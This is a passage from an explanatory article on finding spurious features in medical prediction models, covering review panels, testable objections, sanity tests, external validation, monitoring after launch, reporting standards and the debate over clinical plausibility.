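With five reviewers, the hospital gets about 12 flags, of which only four are right. If it deleted every flagged feature, it would lose eight sound ones. Requiring two reviewers to agree avoids most of the false flags but misses more than half of the spurious features. It makes more sense to treat each flag as a hypothesis and test it on data. If the test confirmed 80% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, the hospital would remove about three spurious features and one sound one.

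Real reviewers are less independent than this, because they trained on the same textbooks. Suppose each has a 50% chance of spotting an obvious fault but only a 10% chance of spotting a false friend. If the faults are split evenly between the two kinds, each reviewer still spots 30% of them on average. Together, the five reviewers would find 97% of the obvious faults and 41% of the false friends, or 69% overall.

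Five clinicians would flag 41% of the false friends but also 41% of the sound features, so a flag would not help to distinguish the two. Ten clinicians would flag 65% of both. Replacing one of the five with someone who knows the data differently, such as a nurse or database engineer, would be better than adding more clinicians. If that person spotted half of the false friends and raised no more false alarms than the others, the group would find 67% of the false friends and still flag only 41% of the sound features.

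### A panel with social scientists

In *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI*, Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) tried out a nine-member panel at Google: a radiologist, an ophthalmologist, a researcher who studies how people use medical devices, two social scientists with training in epidemiology, and four AI researchers. The panel reviewed features that StylEx, an image-editing method, had found in models for eye photographs and chest X-rays. The developers had first checked StylEx on tasks where doctors already knew some of the visible signs, according to Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*.

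The clinicians and AI researchers first described each feature in plain words and suggested a medical explanation. The social scientists and the device researcher then looked for evidence for and against that explanation, and asked how the data had been produced. Finally, the whole panel discussed possible causes and put the feature into one of four categories: a known association, a known association that needs more statistical work, a new one worth studying, or one that probably reflects confounding or another bias.

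One model had associated eyeliner with low haemoglobin, the blood protein that carries oxygen. The clinicians suggested that the model was using eyeliner to identify people who menstruate, since menstruation can cause anaemia and women wear eyeliner more often. The other members asked what else might link the two, and whether the association would hold in photographs of only one sex. If it disappeared among women, eyeliner would be a proxy for sex.

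Another model was more likely to classify a chest X-ray as abnormal if it was overexposed. The panel noted that exposure can depend on the direction of the beam, which depends on how mobile and ill the patient is. This is much the same problem as with the portable X-ray machine.

The panel's explanations were not always convincing. A model that predicted patients' race associated large upper lungs with patients who were not Black. A clinician suggested that the reason was chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which enlarges the lungs and is more common in white Americans. The panel concluded that unequal diagnosis of the disease probably confounded the association. But an X-ray shows lung size whether or not anyone has diagnosed the disease, so unequal diagnosis would matter mainly by changing who gets an X-ray.

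Bennett and colleagues say that each of these hypotheses would need to be tested on data, which they did not do. The study therefore shows that a mixed panel can raise questions that clinicians alone might not ask, but not how many faults the panel missed or how many of its suspicions were right. In UC Davis Health's *Why human review is key to the success of AI* (2026), Courtney Lyles, one of the researchers, also recommends including patient advocates and community members. They may know, for example, why some people never come for a follow-up test.

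### From objection to test

An objection is testable if it names a mechanism and implies something that the data would show:

| Objection | Test |
|---|---|
| Staff measure this only when they are worried | Compare patients with and without a measurement, then compare the values among those who have one |
| The model recognises the hospital or scanner | Score each hospital and scanner separately, or match patients on them |
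| The model repeats what staff already suspect | Count only predictions made before a recorded sign of suspicion |
| The label misses people who had no test | Test a random sample of everyone |

Van Calster and colleagues describe a matching test of a network that predicted hip fractures from X-rays. Its AUROC on held-back patients was 0.78. When the researchers compared only patients of similar age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital variables, such as the scanner and how urgently a doctor had ordered the X-ray, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing.

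The first drop is not necessarily a fault, since age and falls do raise the risk of a fracture. The second is much more worrying, because it left almost no performance that could have come from the network detecting the fracture itself.

A test can also show that an objection to a feature is unfounded. Suppose a reviewer of the kidney model objects to low bicarbonate, a blood value, because doctors might order it only for sick patients. The hospital finds that its laboratory reports bicarbonate for every surgical patient, and that low values predict kidney damage equally well on all wards. The hospital therefore keeps the feature in the model.

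### Sanity tests for images

For images, developers can run some tests before anyone suspects a particular spurious feature. Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, trained networks to detect pancreatic cancer on CT scans. They took 82 scans of healthy pancreases from one public collection and 82 of patients with tumours from another, then made four versions of each scan. For the noise version, they subtracted neighbouring slices to cancel out most of the anatomy and averaged small uniform patches of what remained.

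| Version used for training and testing | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pancreas only | 0.82 |
| Whole scan | 0.95 |
| Whole scan with the pancreas removed | 0.97 |
| Noise only | 0.98 |

A network that recognised cancer should have done best with the pancreas and no better than chance without it. The network may still have detected cancer with the pancreas removed, because a tumour often distorts the organs around it. The noise images have no recognisable anatomy, so the network's score on them almost certainly came from differences between the two collections. The scans came from different makes of scanner, for instance, and Mahmood and colleagues also mention differences in image processing and in the distribution of the contrast dye.

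The test shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the problem. Each held-back set also had only 17 patients. A network could pass all of these tests and still rely on a spurious feature inside the pancreas, such as a difference in how the dye spreads there.

Sanity tests have the advantage of needing no outside patients. According to Mahmood and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discourages developers from using the same test data repeatedly. Developers who repair a model after each disappointing result and retest it on the same patients gradually fit it to those patients.

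### Other hospitals and separate groups

When the developers test the kidney model at another hospital, as is usually advised, they should use the nurse's explanation to choose one that measures every patient's urine output. In the invented records, whether staff had measured urine output gives an AUROC of 0.67 by itself. A second hospital that also leaves catheters in the patients its staff worry about would give a similar figure. At a hospital that measures everyone's output, the figure would drop to 0.5.

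A model can score lower on new data without relying on spurious features. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for heart disease, whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank.

Clinicians can also choose the subgroups in which to test a model. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, a model separated normal from abnormal images with an AUROC of 0.91. Purkayastha and colleagues report that when researchers divided the abnormal images by type, the AUROC was 0.98 for metal implants, 0.86 for fractures and 0.76 for worn joints. The kidney hospital should at least measure its model's performance separately in patients with and without a catheter. Each subgroup needs enough cases. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of at least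 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome, but the invented records include only 80 cases of kidney damage without a catheter.

### After the model goes into use

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, recommend that a hospital first run a new model without showing its output to clinicians. This lets the hospital compare predictions with outcomes before the model can influence treatment. They also recommend that a committee of clinicians and technical staff monitor the model, and that frontline staff have a simple way to report concerns to the committee.

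A model's predicted risks can become less accurate without any change in its AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. Between 2001 and 2011, the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUROC showed no steady decline because the model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before.

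Monitoring a model's inputs can give an earlier warning, since the hospital doesn't have to wait for outcomes. When American hospitals changed their system of diagnostic codes, one in six diagnostic categories suddenly became at least 20% more or less common. Finlayson and colleagues warn that if a hospital adds a laboratory test to a standard package of orders, a model that relies on whether the test was ordered may raise everyone's predicted risk.

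Staff are often the first to know about such changes. If the kidney hospital starts removing catheters sooner to prevent infections, fewer patients will have their urine output measured, and risk scores will fall even though patients' kidneys are no healthier. A nurse could report the new practice on the first day. But the experiments with meaningless drug labels suggest that staff are less likely to notice a fault that has been there from the start.

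### Reporting standards, audits and regulators

Some of these steps overlap with existing standards. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) contains a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. Researchers who follow it define every predictor and say how and when they measured it. If a predictor or outcome requires subjective judgement, they also describe who made that judgement. These details would help a reader find a lactate order or a cost label. But the checklist covers only reporting, so a paper can follow it completely and still describe a bad model.

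*Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* set out plans for a companion tool, now called PROBAST+AI, for judging whether a study's methods are likely to have biased its results. Its predecessor, PROBAST, includes questions about whether every predictor will be available when doctors use the model, and whether researchers defined the outcome without using the predictors. A sepsis model that uses culture orders could pass the first question, because the orders are in the record, but it would fail the second if its label also depends on cultures.

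An algorithmic audit is a review of the finished model. Purkayastha and colleagues use the term for the joint error review they recommend, and they want researchers to publish its results. Under the "medical algorithmic audit", a fuller framework from 2022, developers and hospitals also list in advance how a system might fail and whom each failure would harm. Clinicians' knowledge is most useful for making this list, but the list is unlikely to include a false friend.

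Regulators mostly rely on transparency and human oversight. According to mlib, in *The doctor's blind spot*, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-based devices by the end of 2025 and now emphasises transparency about bias and oversight throughout a product's life. The European Union's AI Act classes most medical AI as high-risk and requires its developers to manage risks, document the system, meet data quality standards and provide for human oversight. Oversight will probably catch few spurious features if doctors look at one prediction at a time. The clinicians in Jabbour's study did that, and heat maps barely helped them.

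### Does a model have to make sense?

Researchers disagree about how much clinicians' judgement should count. On one view, a hospital shouldn't use a model unless the basis for its predictions makes clinical sense. Futoma and colleagues come close to this view when they ask whether a correct model is "right for the right reasons", and they cite the asthma rule as a warning. Lyles likewise says that hospitals "can't rely on algorithms alone".

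On the other view, only measured results count. In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) ask for better labels, calibration, external validation, an analysis of whether the model leads to better decisions, and monitoring after launch. Their list does not include a requirement that clinicians find the features plausible. In a paper in *Science*, Boris Babic and colleagues argue that people overstate the benefits of requiring explainable models and underestimate the drawbacks, according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. Doctors also prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

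Plausibility to clinicians is a poor requirement for using a model, because it would have excluded the knee-pain network and allowed the lactate order, the cost algorithm's diagnoses and the kidney model's urine output.

But a model's measured performance is only as meaningful as the label it is tested against. The cost algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, and testing it on millions more would only have confirmed this. A randomised trial could have exposed the problem, but only if its designers had chosen health as the outcome and analysed the two groups separately. Trials are also slow and expensive, so a hospital can't run a new one after every change of scanner or software.

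Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever validated once and for all, because patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. Even good results from dozens of hospitals would not guarantee that a model works at the next one, or at the same ones in five years. They recommend that each hospital test a model locally before using it, then monitor and update it regularly.

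Futoma and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same variation. They imagine a model that helps one hospital prevent outbreaks of a contagious infection but fails at a second, because only the first has a programme to control antibiotic use. They argue that the first hospital should keep using the model, since it can be useful there without working everywhere. They even accept features that reflect local habits, which often predict well. But the first hospital needs to know that its model depends on the antibiotic programme, so that it can update the model if the programme ends.

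Past performance cannot reveal this, because the scores would look the same until the programme stopped, so somebody has to understand why the model works. The kidney hospital might reasonably keep urine output in its model if the predictions are useful on its own wards. It should then record that the variable depends on who has a catheter, and test the model again before changing its catheter policy.
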